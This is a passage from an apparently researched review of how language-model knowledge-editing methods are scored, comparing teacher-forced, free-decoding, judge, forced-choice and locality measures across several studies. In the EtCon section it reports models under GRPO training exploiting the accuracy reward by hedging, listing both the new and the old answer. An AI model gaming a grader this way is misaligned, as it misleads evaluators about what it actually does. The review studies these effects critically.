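| Retrieved facts in the prompt | 80.0 | 36.5 | 50.5 |
| No edit | 61.4 | 9.5 | 20.0 |

MEMIT ranks first on CounterFact's usual score, which compares the probabilities of the new and old answers, and last on the match ratio. Pohl and colleagues write that it also ranks last in the string search, but in their results LoRA ranks lower on both models they tested. A paper that reported only the usual CounterFact score would make MEMIT look like the best of the four methods.

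The reason for MEMIT's lead is less clear. The scores appear to combine prompts about the edited fact with prompts about neighbouring facts, for which the old answer is still right. This would explain how the unedited model reaches 61%. MEMIT might lead because it is good at raising the new answer above the old one, or because it disturbs neighbouring facts less than a prompt full of edits does.

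The unedited model's scores matter for the other methods too. On zsRE, unedited GPT-J scores 27.8% with teacher forcing and 6.6% in the string search. A high starting score can exaggerate an edit's success or hide an improvement. On MQuAKE, where questions require the model to combine several facts, MEMIT raises GPT-J's teacher-forced score only from 20.4% to 21.1%, but raises its string-search score from 5.0% to 15.3%.

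String search was more accurate than its odd mistakes suggest. Pohl and colleagues found few false negatives once the output had at least 10 tokens, while false positives increased beyond about 30 tokens. The search limits of 16 and 30 tokens in other editing studies fall within this range. However, the human raters considered only the model's first answer, so these error rates do not show whether the rest of the output was fit for a user to read.

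### Three editors scored in three ways

Gu and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit by putting 1,000 zsRE facts into the same model with each editor. RLEdit treats a sequence of edits as a reinforcement-learning problem, and UltraEdit computes its changes without a training stage. These are the reliability scores, in per cent, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Editor | Llama: teacher forcing | Exact match | Judge | Qwen: teacher forcing | Exact match | Judge |
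|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 41.9 | 13.2 | 22.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 | 90.6 | 64.0 | 53.7 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 | 86.0 | 42.9 | 41.2 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 74.2 | 23.3 | 31.3 |

Subtracting the unedited model's score gives a fairer measure of each editor's effect. AlphaEdit gains about 50 points on Llama with teacher forcing, 60 with exact match and 50 with the judge, so teacher forcing exaggerates its final score but not its improvement. UltraEdit gains 44, 40 and 23 points respectively, so its improvement is about twice as large with teacher forcing as with the judge.

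For RLEdit on Llama, the judge's score is almost 14 points lower than exact match, even though a judge should accept every output that is identical to the gold answer. The most likely explanation is that the exact-match test covered only the start of the output, while the judge's input also included the text that followed.

Gu and colleagues argue that asking a judge to compare an output of up to 512 tokens with such a short target introduces bias. They do not test the effect of length, and the study they cite is about position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an option because of where it appears. The 512 tokens are an upper limit, and a model that stops after its answer produces far fewer. If the model adds several hundred tokens of false or repetitive text, rejecting the output is reasonable in a test of whether people can use it. Judging the same outputs in full and cut to the target's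 length would show how much of the loss comes from the judge.

Their objection to the judge's running time is easier to accept. Teacher forcing took three seconds for the whole test, and exact match on free answers took just under two minutes. The judge would have taken almost 11 hours processing one answer at a time, but the actual run processed 100 in parallel.

### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

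A correct free answer shows that the model produces the new fact in response to a particular prompt, but not that the new fact has replaced the old one. To investigate this, Gu and colleagues gave the edited model the question with its own original answer as option A and the gold answer as option B, and required it to reply with a letter. A second version added an "uncertain" option.

Gu and colleagues use the term surface compliance for cases in which the model writes the gold answer freely but does not select it in the forced choice. In their example, an edited model answered "DC Universe" when asked which fictional universe Superman belongs to, but went back to its old answer, "New Gods", when it saw both options. The table compares how often the Llama models wrote and selected the gold answer, in per cent:

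| Editor | Wrote it (exact match) | Selected it |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 |

If both tests used the same questions, at least 31% of RLEdit's edits and 21% of UltraEdit's must be cases of surface compliance. AlphaEdit's two scores are almost equal, so the problem depends heavily on the editor. Gu and colleagues write that RLEdit and UltraEdit make the model choose the gold answer less often than it does without editing, but in these results both score slightly above the unedited model.

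After RLEdit, the model selected the gold answer less than half the time, even though the gold answer's log probability was on average 8.17 higher than the old answer's. If the logarithms are natural, that is a ratio of about 3,500 to 1. An edit with this margin would easily pass CounterFact's comparison of the two probabilities.

Gu and colleagues then added a short passage to the prompt. When the passage supported the old answer, AlphaEdit's share of gold choices fell from 79% to 6%, which they take as a sign that the edited memory is fragile. But when the passage supported the gold answer, the unedited model's share rose from 34% to 89%. A passage in the prompt can therefore outweigh what the model has stored, whether from training or from an edit.

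In another experiment, Gu and colleagues edited the same 1,000 facts three times, first to the true answers, then to false ones and finally back to the true ones. AlphaEdit's share of gold choices fell from 79% after the first round to 57% after the third, and RLEdit's fell from 42% to 28%. They attribute the decline to residues of the earlier, conflicting edits. But the model had received 3,000 edits by the end, and they did not run a comparison with 3,000 different facts, so general damage from the number of edits could also explain the decline.

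### Negated prompts and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, instead tested edited models with negated prompts. If an edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, the model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it should not give the same completion after "is not". They also asked the model whether it was true or false that her mother tongue is English.

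They tested nine editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. All nine locate a fact in the model's layers and change the weights there. The table gives the range across the editors for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent. The first two columns show how often the model produced the edit's target, and the last shows how often it judged the new statement to be true.

| Dataset | Original prompt | Negated prompt | True-or-false question |
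|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 96–98 | 67–77 | 46–77 |
| zsRE | 94–96 | 83–89 | 60–71 |
| MQuAKE | 78–97 | 52–65 | 16–34 |
| WikiCounterfact | 65–78 | 4–8 | 46–66 |

On three of the datasets, the edited model usually gave the target even when the prompt contained "not". In the reverse experiment, the edit itself was negative, for example that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English, and the model still completed the positive CounterFact prompts with the target 76% to 86% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits mainly link the subject's name to the target and make little use of the words in between.

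The results do not fully support their claim that every editor collapses on every dataset. On WikiCounterfact, edited models produced the target after negated prompts in fewer than one in ten cases. There are also no results for the unedited model on negated prompts, although a model may handle negation badly before any edit. If the original model often wrote "French" after "is not", the edit may not be the reason it still does.

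The true-or-false test is better in this respect because Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model had called true both before and after the edit. The scores were still well below those for the original prompts, and they were even lower for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at 27% to 37% on CounterFact.

### Whether the stricter tests are fair

Multiple-choice tests can also be biased, because language models may favour an option for its letter or position. Gu and colleagues cite earlier research on this and tried both orders of the options and three wordings of the prompt. The order changed the unedited model's share of gold choices by only one to two points. The form of the test mattered more, as the share was about 40% with two options and about 50% with the "uncertain" option, compared with 34% in the main results. AlphaEdit's 79% is well above this range, but RLEdit's 42% and UltraEdit's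 37% fall within it, so those two results are weak evidence that the model's preference changed.

Gu and colleagues checked the order and wording only on the unedited model. An edit might also reduce a model's ability to follow the format, and the forced choice would then measure general damage along with the missing fact. This is a real possibility after 1,000 edits, or after 2,000 in the tests with negated prompts, and studies disagree about how well even AlphaEdit works over long runs of edits.

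The choice of questions is another difficulty. Gu and colleagues kept only facts for which the unedited model repeated its original answer after reading a passage it had written. These firmly held beliefs are probably harder to change than average. The judge also accepted 34% of the unedited model's free answers. The prompts in the two tests may have produced different answers, but if some of the "old" answers were already acceptable, the model was choosing between two correct options on those questions.

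The forced choice also puts the old answer in the prompt, which few users would do. The free answer is the more relevant test for someone who only wants the right reply to an ordinary question. The forced choice matters more when the old fact must be removed, for example because it is private. Even a model that passes may still reveal the fact, since Baser and colleagues recovered the original answers to about 80% of edited facts by adding a learned prefix to the prompt, without changing the weights.

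There is also evidence that edits affect answers to questions other than the edited one. Ye and colleagues asked edited chat models questions that take several steps to answer, one of which uses the new fact. For example, if an edit makes Keir Starmer the British prime minister, a question might ask who the prime minister's spouse is. On the judge's scale of 0 to 100, ROME raised the factuality score from 3.4 to 55.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 6.4 to 65.8 for Qwen3.5-9B. Ye and colleagues report that human ratings closely matched the judge's.

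In 81% of its correct answers, the edited Qwen model wrote the new fact first and then reasoned from it. An edit could produce this pattern just by making the model write the right name at the first step, because the name then becomes part of the input for the next step. The pattern shows that free decoding can help an edited model, but it does not prove that the new fact has replaced the old one in the weights.

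## Many edits in a row and unrelated facts

When edits accumulate in one model, they can damage one another and change answers that should have stayed the same. Teacher forcing can hide both kinds of damage.

### A thousand edits one at a time

Yang and colleagues put 1,000 QAEdit facts into each model one at a time and then tested the final model. They used questions that all of the unedited models had answered wrongly. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the scores in per cent were:

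| Editor | Reliability, older protocol | Reliability, WILD | Locality, older protocol | Locality, WILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 97.3 | 53.1 | 42.0 | 7.2 |
| WISE | 80.2 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 18.4 |
| GRACE | 37.0 | 1.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 11.4 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 5.7 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After 1,000 edits, FT-M looks almost perfect under the older protocol and WISE looks good. When the models answer freely, FT-M gets about half of the questions right and WISE gets a fifth. ROME, MEMIT and MEND already collapse under the older protocol, and WILD confirms their failure. Teacher-forced scoring therefore hides partial damage more than it hides total collapse.

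This is what one would expect from how the test works. A partly damaged model may start an answer wrongly but still complete a name once the tester supplies the beginning. A collapsed model produces much the same text whatever the input, so supplying a few correct tokens can't help it. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, by Jung, Son and Lim, gives examples of this collapse after 1,000 edits. The model edited with MEMIT answered four different questions by repeating the word "United", and one edited with R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, produced fragments that look like computer code.

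GRACE's 37% has a different explanation, since its locality of 100% shows that the model still answers unrelated questions as before. The score is probably only partial credit, because it is close to the 38% that GRACE had on paraphrases after single edits, when its replacements rarely took effect.

After sequential editing, reliability differs most between the two protocols for FT-M on Llama-3-8b with zsRE, which scores 87.9% under the older protocol and 1.3% under WILD. Locality for the same model is 11.7% and 0.1%, respectively. Yang and colleagues did not repeat their controlled study after sequential editing, so it is unclear how much of this gap comes from the supplied tokens and how much from the prompt or from answers that don't stop.

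On QAEdit under WILD, the editors other than FT-M have an average reliability of about 2.8%, not the 9.3% that Yang and colleagues report. The 9.3% figure includes FT-M, which averages 40.5%. The paper's average locality of 21.3% comes mostly from GRACE's perfect scores, as the other five editors average about 4%.

Grouping edits into batches helps some editors and harms others. On Llama-3-8b, MEMIT did best with all the edits in a single batch and got much worse as the batches became smaller, while FT-M did best with one edit at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because MEMIT computes the change for each fact separately before combining them, whereas FT-M minimises an average loss over the batch and may neglect individual facts. Neither editor reached 30% after 1,000 edits at any batch size.

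Yang and colleagues also applied MEMIT in five batches of 20 edits, retesting every earlier batch after each new one. The first batch scored well at the start and then declined sharply as more edits were added, so the model was losing old edits. It was also becoming harder to edit, since later batches scored lower even immediately after they were applied.

### Paired scores for AlphaEdit and GLIME

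Jung, Son and Lim report teacher-forced and free scores side by side for seven editors, including their own, GLIME. They made all edits one at a time and tested the model at the end. The teacher-forced score is the match ratio. The free score, which uses a prompt in chat format, is the share of outputs that contain the gold string. These are the reliability scores, in per cent, for the two strongest editors:

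| Model and dataset | AlphaEdit, teacher forcing | AlphaEdit, free | GLIME, teacher forcing | GLIME, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MQuAKE | 91.2 | 60.4 | 93.7 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zsRE | 88.2 | 53.8 | 91.5 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MQuAKE | 98.6 | 20.1 | 95.8 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, zsRE | 98.4 | 35.4 | 94.8 | 41.7 |

On MQuAKE with Llama, GLIME leads by less than three points under teacher forcing and by almost 23 under free decoding. With Qwen, the choice of score reverses the ranking. AlphaEdit is slightly ahead on both datasets under teacher forcing but behind on both under free decoding, by 57 points on MQuAKE.

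GLIME is a form of fine-tuning that tries to keep earlier edits and the model's general behaviour intact. For each edit it minimises

L = −log p(new answer | prompt) + L_pref + 0.1 · L_replay.

L_replay is the same editing loss on a few earlier edits, which the model practises again. L_pref comes from ordinary user requests that have nothing to do with the edit, each with a better and a worse reply:

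L_pref = −log σ(log p(better reply | request) − log p(worse reply | request)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This loss is small when the model clearly favours the better reply. Finally, GLIME removes from each weight update the part that points in directions used by earlier updates. If the columns of B are those directions and G is the gradient, the update uses G(I − BBᵀ).

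Jung and colleagues present the preference loss as their answer to the gap between teacher forcing and free decoding. In their ablation on MQuAKE with Llama, however, removing only the preference loss lowers free reliability from 83.0% to 82.6%, whereas removing only the replayed edits lowers it to 65.7%. The preference loss matters far more in a multiple-choice test of the edited facts, where removing it lowers the score from 63.3% to 1.4%. It also protects unrelated answers, since removing it lowers locality by 19 points.

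Decoding alone doesn't explain the gap between the two scores. After 1,000 edits, the model edited with AlphaEdit should have completed "Frank R. Strayer is a citizen of" with "Canada", but it replied that it had no information on Strayer. If "Canada" is a single token, greedy decoding and teacher forcing must agree on it when the prompt is the same, so any difference must come from the prompt or the scoring rule. A chat format is more likely to produce a refusal than an unfinished sentence is.

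In several rows, the free score is higher. Some of these rows are for editors that have collapsed, such as R-ROME on MQuAKE with Llama, whose score rises from 2.6% to 7.4%. The increases in locality are more informative. GRACE's locality on MQuAKE rises from 57.1% to 71.4% with Llama and from 37.3% to 68.4% with Qwen, and AlphaEdit's rises from 36.1% to 51.3% with Qwen. This is probably because the string search accepts an answer that comes a few words into a sentence.

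The string search could also accept wrong answers, so Jung and colleagues had GPT-4o judge Llama's free answers on MQuAKE. GLIME's reliability was 77.5% with the judge and 83.0% with the search. The 5.5-point difference may come from outputs that contain the right words without giving the right answer.

### Three free-decoding results for AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit's free-decoding score on zsRE varies enormously between studies. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EtCon*, a paper that adds a second training stage after the edit, report 18.7% for AlphaEdit without that stage. Jung and colleagues report 53.8%, and Gu and colleagues report 78.0% with exact match. All three tested Llama models with 8 billion parameters after hundreds of edits:

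| | Li and colleagues | Jung and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 18.7% | 53.8% | 78.0% |
| Model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Edits | 1,000 | 743 | 1,000 |
| Batching | one at a time | one at a time | not specified |
| Prompt | instruction to reason step by step, then the question | question in chat format | not specified for exact match |
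| End of output | the model's stop token | 16 tokens at most | not specified for exact match |
| Grader | GPT-4.1 as judge | search for the gold string | exact match |

The grader probably explains only part of the spread. With a judge, Gu and colleagues' score rises to 84.4%, which is even further from Li and colleagues' result. The judge in *EtCon* also doesn't reject an answer just for being long. It is instructed to find the model's final answer and compare it with the gold answer, and to reject any output that contradicts itself.

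The prompt is a more likely cause. Li and colleagues ask the model to reason before it answers, so an edit that only changes the first few words after a question may not affect the conclusion. He and colleagues saw the same problem in edited reasoning models, which started with the new fact and then abandoned it as they reasoned. By contrast, Jung and colleagues' 16-token limit leaves a model almost no room to change its answer.

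The models also started from different levels, answering 2.8% of the questions correctly before any edits in Li and colleagues' test and 18.1% in Gu and colleagues' exact-match test. Editing raised these scores by about 16 and 60 points, so the different starting points explain only a small part of the gap.

There is good evidence that the edited models themselves differed. In Li and colleagues' test, locality fell from 38.6% to 6.3% after AlphaEdit's edits. Gu and colleagues' judge accepted 44.4% of the answers to unrelated questions before editing and 42.1% afterwards. The reasoning prompt can't fully explain this difference, because the unedited model reached 38.6% with the same prompt. The prompt may still make the damage more visible, since a damaged model has more chances to go wrong in a long answer.

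Batching could produce such a difference. *HiEdit* (2026), a paper on another lifelong editor, notes that earlier researchers usually made edits in batches of 20 or 100. With batches of 100, 1,000 facts require only ten changes to the weights. If Gu and colleagues used batches like these, their model was updated far fewer times than Li and colleagues' model. In *HiEdit*'s test of 8,000 single edits on Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 16.2% on zsRE but 73.1% on CounterFact. But batching can't explain the gap between Li and colleagues and Jung and colleagues, because both made their edits one at a time.

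The number of edits matters over longer runs. *BetaEdit* (2026), which proposes a successor to AlphaEdit, reports that AlphaEdit's zsRE score with a Qwen3 model was 97.9% after 300 edits, 89.1% after 5,000 and zero after 10,000. On CounterFact, it reports a score of zero for AlphaEdit after 5,000 edits. Jung and colleagues saw a sharp drop on Llama after around 3,000. The point of collapse depends on the model and the data, but the difference between 743 and 1,000 edits is small by comparison.

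AlphaEdit's settings are another possible cause, since Ren and colleagues found that changing one of them could shift its single-edit score by more than 20 points. Running all three tests on the same edited model would separate the effect of the test from that of the editing. Until someone does this, an "autoregressive" score from one paper can't serve as a baseline for another, even if both use the same editor and dataset.

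### How a preset answer enters the locality score

The natural way to measure locality is to compare the model's answers before and after the edit. Many tests instead compute a match ratio against a preset answer from the dataset.

Teacher-forced locality can mislead when the unedited model would never have given the preset answer. In Jung and colleagues' tests, unedited Llama scores 57.1% on MQuAKE and 38.8% on zsRE. GRACE has exactly the same scores, as expected, because it leaves the weights unchanged. A reader who took 38.8% as the share of unrelated knowledge that survived would wrongly conclude that GRACE had destroyed most of it. AlphaEdit's 38.4% on zsRE could be misread in the same way, but it is only 0.4 points below the unedited model's score.

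Yang and colleagues appear to compare the edited model with the original, since GRACE scores 100% in their tests. Their older protocol still puts the preset answer into the input. In one QAEdit record, the question is when the clock tower in London was built, and the preset answer is 1859. Even if the edited model would begin its answer differently from the original, the two may make the same prediction after "18", and the test then counts that position as preserved.

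For single edits to Llama-3-8b, Yang and colleagues found these locality scores, in per cent:

| Editor | zsRE, older protocol | zsRE, WILD | CounterFact, older protocol | CounterFact, WILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 95.3 | 59.7 | 24.3 | 13.8 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 92.3 | 93.1 | 84.5 |
| MEMIT | 98.8 | 88.9 | 91.8 | 82.8 |
| WISE | 99.3 | 87.3 | 84.7 | 93.1 |
| GRACE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

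Yang and colleagues conclude that a single edit generally has little effect on the rest of the model. This is reasonable for ROME and MEMIT, but not for FT-M on this model. On zsRE, one FT-M edit appears to change about 5% of unrelated predictions under the older protocol, but about 40% of unrelated answers under WILD. The CounterFact scores are lower still, probably because its locality questions are about subjects closely related to the edited one.

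WISE's locality on CounterFact is higher under WILD on all three models, probably because WISE often fails to apply its edits when the prompt includes an instruction, so the model answers with its original weights. An editor that does nothing has perfect locality, so GRACE's 100% locality is not evidence of good editing when its reliability is close to zero.

### Comparing the edited model with the original

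In their 2026 paper on edit locality, Liu and colleagues propose giving the original and edited models only the question, without a preset answer, and comparing their distributions for the next token. Since the input ends with the question, no part of any answer can influence the result.

One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they move apart. The other is easier to read. If S_k is the set of the k most probable next tokens for the original model and S\*_k the set for the edited one, the top-k overlap is

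|S_k ∩ S\*_k| / k.

With k = 1, this is the share of questions for which both models have the same most probable first token. The share of greedy answers that stayed the same word for word can't be higher, because answers that begin differently can't be identical.

Liu and colleagues tested ten editors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with 2,000 edits in a single batch. The table shows the zsRE results for five of them, in per cent:

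| Editor | Teacher-forced match with preset answer | Top-1 overlap with original model |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 38.6 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 39.3 | 53.1 |
| MEMIT | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 45.3 | 32.6 |
| AdaEdit | 48.0 | 13.8 |
| RLEdit | 36.7 | 1.7 |

Four of the five edited models score higher than the unedited model on the teacher-forced measure. The measure therefore doesn't show how well an edit preserves the original behaviour, because no model can resemble the original more closely than the original does. RLEdit loses only two points on this measure, although its most probable first token changed for more than 98% of the questions.

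These results weaken a common argument for AlphaEdit. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) confirmed that its probability-based scores stay high after 2,000 sequential edits, and took the nearly constant specificity as a sign that the edits preserve unrelated knowledge. In Liu and colleagues' test, AlphaEdit's teacher-forced locality rose by almost seven points, yet the first token changed for two thirds of the questions. The two studies batched their edits differently, but a steady score of this kind is weak evidence that the model's answers stayed the same.

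Liu and colleagues also varied the strength of MEMIT's penalty for disturbing other knowledge by a factor of 10,000. On zsRE, the teacher-forced score stayed between 39% and 43%, while the top-1 overlap fell from 83% with the strongest penalty to 29% with the weakest. The new measure is clearly more sensitive, but the experiment is partly circular because it uses the size of internal changes as the standard for locality. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the penalty doesn't fully determine how well a model preserves its knowledge.

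Their measure also has a weakness: the first token can change even when the fact does not. The unedited model often starts with a phrase or a full sentence, while zsRE edits train it to start with the answer itself. For example, a model that used to write "The answer is Hugo Weaving" may now write "Hugo Weaving", which changes the first token although the model has lost no knowledge. There are signs of this shift in the results, where the share of locality questions on which every token of the preset answer ranks first rises from 0.2% before editing to 6.8% with AlphaEdit and 10.0% with AdaEdit.

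AlphaEdit's top-1 overlap is 71.2% on a version of CounterFact, where the prompts are unfinished sentences and leave less room for such changes. The 32.6% on zsRE therefore probably exaggerates the loss of knowledge. RLEdit's overlap is below 3% on both datasets, which is harder to explain by wording alone. But RLEdit is designed for sequences of edits and may work poorly with a single batch of 2,000.

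In Gu and colleagues' tests, 1,000 sequential edits with RLEdit raised the teacher-forced score on unrelated questions from 38.2% to 49.2%, but lowered the scores for free answers from 16.2% to 14.2% by exact match and from 44.4% to 41.0% by the judge. These scores compare the model with preset answers, so they miss any change from one wrong answer to another. A judge that compared the complete free answers of the original and edited models could catch such changes and still accept a new wording of the same fact.

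## Why edits fail in free answers and attempts to repair them

Researchers have offered three explanations for why edits that score well with teacher forcing so often fail when the model answers freely. The explanations lead to different predictions about when edits will fail and what kind of training will help, so attempts to repair the problem also test the explanations.

### Three explanations

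Li and colleagues, who developed EtCon, attribute the failure of edits in free answers to exposure bias. Editing methods train the model with the correct earlier tokens in the input, but a deployed model continues from its own text. If exposure bias is the main cause, edits should fail once the model has written something that was not in the training text, and training on the model's own output should help.

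This explanation is incomplete for short, direct answers. If every teacher-forced prediction is correct, greedy decoding from the same prompt also produces the gold answer. With only the question as the prompt, ROME's score fell by less than two points when Yang and colleagues stopped supplying the gold tokens. The model's own text matters more when the model reasons before answering, because the answer then follows a long passage that was not in the edit's training text.

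Another explanation is that edits overfit to one prompt. Ye and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. An edit fits the model to a distribution p that contains only the edit's own text, such as a question followed by its new answer. For any other text z, p(z) = 0, so the training loss is the same whatever the model writes after z. Many different models therefore fit the edit equally well, and the editor's design and settings determine which one results.

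Ye and colleagues also looked at what three models had learned from MEMIT's edits. The models preferred the edit's new object to the correct answer in 70% to 75% of cases when the prompt asked about a different property of the edited subject, but in only 18% to 21% when it asked about the same property of a different subject. This suggests that MEMIT often links the new object to the subject's name rather than to the particular fact, which fits what Liu and colleagues found with negated prompts.

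If overfitting is the main cause, edits should fail as soon as the prompt changes, even at the first token of the answer, and training on more varied prompts should help. Overfitting would also explain the case that concerns Li and colleagues, in which the model's own reasoning follows the question, because the edit was not trained on that text either.

A third possibility is that many edits together damage the model's ability to write. If so, free answers to unrelated questions should also get worse, and protecting the rest of the model should improve the edited answers even with the same training text. Such damage can't explain most failures after single edits, since a single ROME edit leaves most unrelated answers unchanged.

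### EtCon's two training stages

EtCon, short for "edit then consolidate", first edits the model by fine-tuning and then trains it on its own answers to the same questions.

In the first stage, the unedited model writes step-by-step reasoning for each question, and Li and colleagues replace its final answer with the new fact. They then fine-tune feed-forward matrices in five layers on this text. For each target token, let r be its current probability divided by its probability before the edit. The loss is the average of

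−min(r, 1 + ε),

with ε = 0.6. Once a token is 1.6 times as probable as before, the loss no longer rewards any increase. This limits how much one edit can change the model, but the training still uses teacher forcing.

The second stage uses GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The model writes eight answers to each question, and a program gives each one a reward:

R = 0.7 · accuracy + 0.05 · format + 0.15 · cleanliness + 0.1 · consistency.

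Each term is 0 or 1. Accuracy measures whether the final answer matches the gold answer, and format measures whether the output has the required layout. Cleanliness measures whether the output is free of superfluous text, and consistency measures whether the reasoning agrees with the answer.

GRPO makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose two of the eight answers get the full reward of 1, and the other six are wrong but otherwise fine, so they get 0.3 each. The average is 0.475, so the right answers are 0.525 above it and the wrong ones 0.175 below. A penalty keeps the model close to its state after the first stage.

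Li and colleagues also added GRPO to other editors. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on zsRE, with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, in per cent:

| Model | Reliability before GRPO | Reliability after | Generalization before | Generalization after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.8 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| FT-M | 16.6 | 62.9 | 15.5 | 52.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7 | 50.4 | 14.0 | 38.7 |

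EtCon reaches 73.5% reliability and 63.1% generalization with both of its own stages. The second stage takes a lot of compute. Fifteen training steps took about an hour, and a full run has 100 steps on eight H800 graphics processors.

### Whether the facts were already stored

Li and colleagues infer that the edits had already stored the facts and that GRPO taught the models to use them. Their main evidence is that GRPO hardly improved the unedited model.

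That result has a simpler explanation. If all eight answers to a question are wrong and otherwise equally good, they earn the same reward and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. If the answers sampled in training are right as often as those in the test, a model with a 2.8% success rate will have at least one right answer among eight on at most 20% of the questions, and a model with a 16.6% success rate will have one on at most 77%. The edit may only need to make the right answer appear occasionally. GRPO itself can then teach the fact, because it trains on the same facts as the edit and its accuracy reward depends on the gold answer.

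Other results from the paper further support the inference. On CounterFact, EtCon's first stage raises reliability only from 0.6% to 3.3%, but adding GRPO brings it to 67.1%. On zsRE, the unedited model started from a similar level and gained almost nothing from GRPO. Although the datasets differ, the first stage probably changed something that the free-answer score doesn't show.

That change may be small, since the loss stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it reaches 1.6 times its earlier value. Even if this limit resets in each of the five training passes, the probability rises only about tenfold in total, for example from 0.1% to 1%. Li and colleagues do not report teacher-forced scores or answer probabilities between the two stages, so it is unclear how firmly the model had stored the facts.

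Learning to finish cleanly explains some of the gain but probably not most of it. Reliability on CounterFact falls from 67.1% to 56.1% without the cleanliness reward and to 51.6% without the consistency reward, both still far above 3.3%. Generalization falls more, from 53.4% to 22.4% without the cleanliness reward and to 27.2% without the consistency reward.

Without these rewards, some models learned to exploit the accuracy check. One edit gives Fernando Santos, a Portuguese football coach, United States citizenship. In one output, the model reasoned that he was Portuguese but gave "United States of America, Portugal" as its final answer. In another, it named the United States and immediately corrected this to Portugal. GRPO had taught the models to include the new answer while their reasoning still relied on the old fact. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) guards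 against such hedging by requiring the first 50 tokens to contain the new object but not the old one.

A better test would be to edit all the facts, run GRPO on half of them and then test the other half. If GRPO teaches the model to use stored facts, the untrained half should improve too. If it teaches the answers themselves, most of the improvement should be in the trained half. A second test would be to remove the accuracy reward and keep the other three, which would show how much the model gains from format and clean endings alone. The paper includes neither test.

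Multi-step questions are an indirect check because GRPO did not train on them. On a version of MQuAKE, the model edited with EtCon correctly answered 54% of direct questions about the edited facts, 24% of two-step questions and 33% of four-step questions, compared with 20%, 14% and 10% for AlphaEdit. The model edited with EtCon therefore learned more than fixed replies to the training questions. But all the edited facts had gone through both stages, so these results don't show at which stage the model learned them.

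GRPO could not repair a model that had already collapsed. After AlphaEdit applied edits from QAEdit to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model answered none of the edited questions correctly, and its score on C-Eval, a general knowledge exam, had fallen from 79.5% to 23%. GRPO changed neither score. General damage to the model is the best explanation for these failures.

### Fine-tuning in the ordinary way

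Yang, Tang and colleagues got much better free answers without training on the model's own output. In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, they argue that fine-tuning seemed to edit models poorly because researchers had finished training on each fact before starting the next. Ordinary fine-tuning instead makes several passes, called epochs, over the whole set of facts.

A comparison of the two training orders used FT-M to edit 1,000 zsRE facts, in five groups, into Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With one fact at a time, the final success rate was 51% for the first group and 96% for the last, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones. With ordinary epochs, every group ended at 97% or higher. AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, improved from 3.8% to 90.5%. FT-L stayed at zero because it trains only on the last token of the answer.

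Training in ordinary epochs only partly preserved the model's general abilities. Its average score on five general benchmarks was 57% before editing, 28% after training on one fact at a time and 39% after ordinary epochs. Using mini-batches, so that each update depends on several facts, recovered much of the remaining loss.

Yang, Tang and colleagues also tested 160 places to fine-tune in Llama, covering five choices in each of its 32 layers. Reliability was close to perfect almost everywhere. Early layers gave the best results on paraphrases, while later layers did less damage to general abilities, so they chose one feed-forward matrix in layer 22. The combined method is called LocFT-BF. After 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the WILD scores in per cent were:

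| Editor | zsRE reliability | zsRE generalization | CounterFact reliability | CounterFact generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 99.7 | 33.2 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 65.3 | 33.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 94.3 | 39.9 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 | 22.7 | 68.3 | 31.2 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 71.9 | 48.5 |

LocFT-BF trains only on gold prefixes, yet the edited model answers almost every question correctly when it decodes freely. Gold-prefix training alone therefore doesn't make short answers fail. The training targets include an end token, which probably helps the model stop.

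The lower generalization scores are much more consistent with overfitting to the prompt. CounterFact's paraphrases in this test put unrelated text before the original prompt. MEMIT and AlphaEdit train with random text there, which may be why they do better on these paraphrases. When Yang, Tang and colleagues trained LocFT-BF on five such variants of each prompt, still using gold prefixes, its generalization rose from 33% to 51% on Llama and from 12% to 45% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

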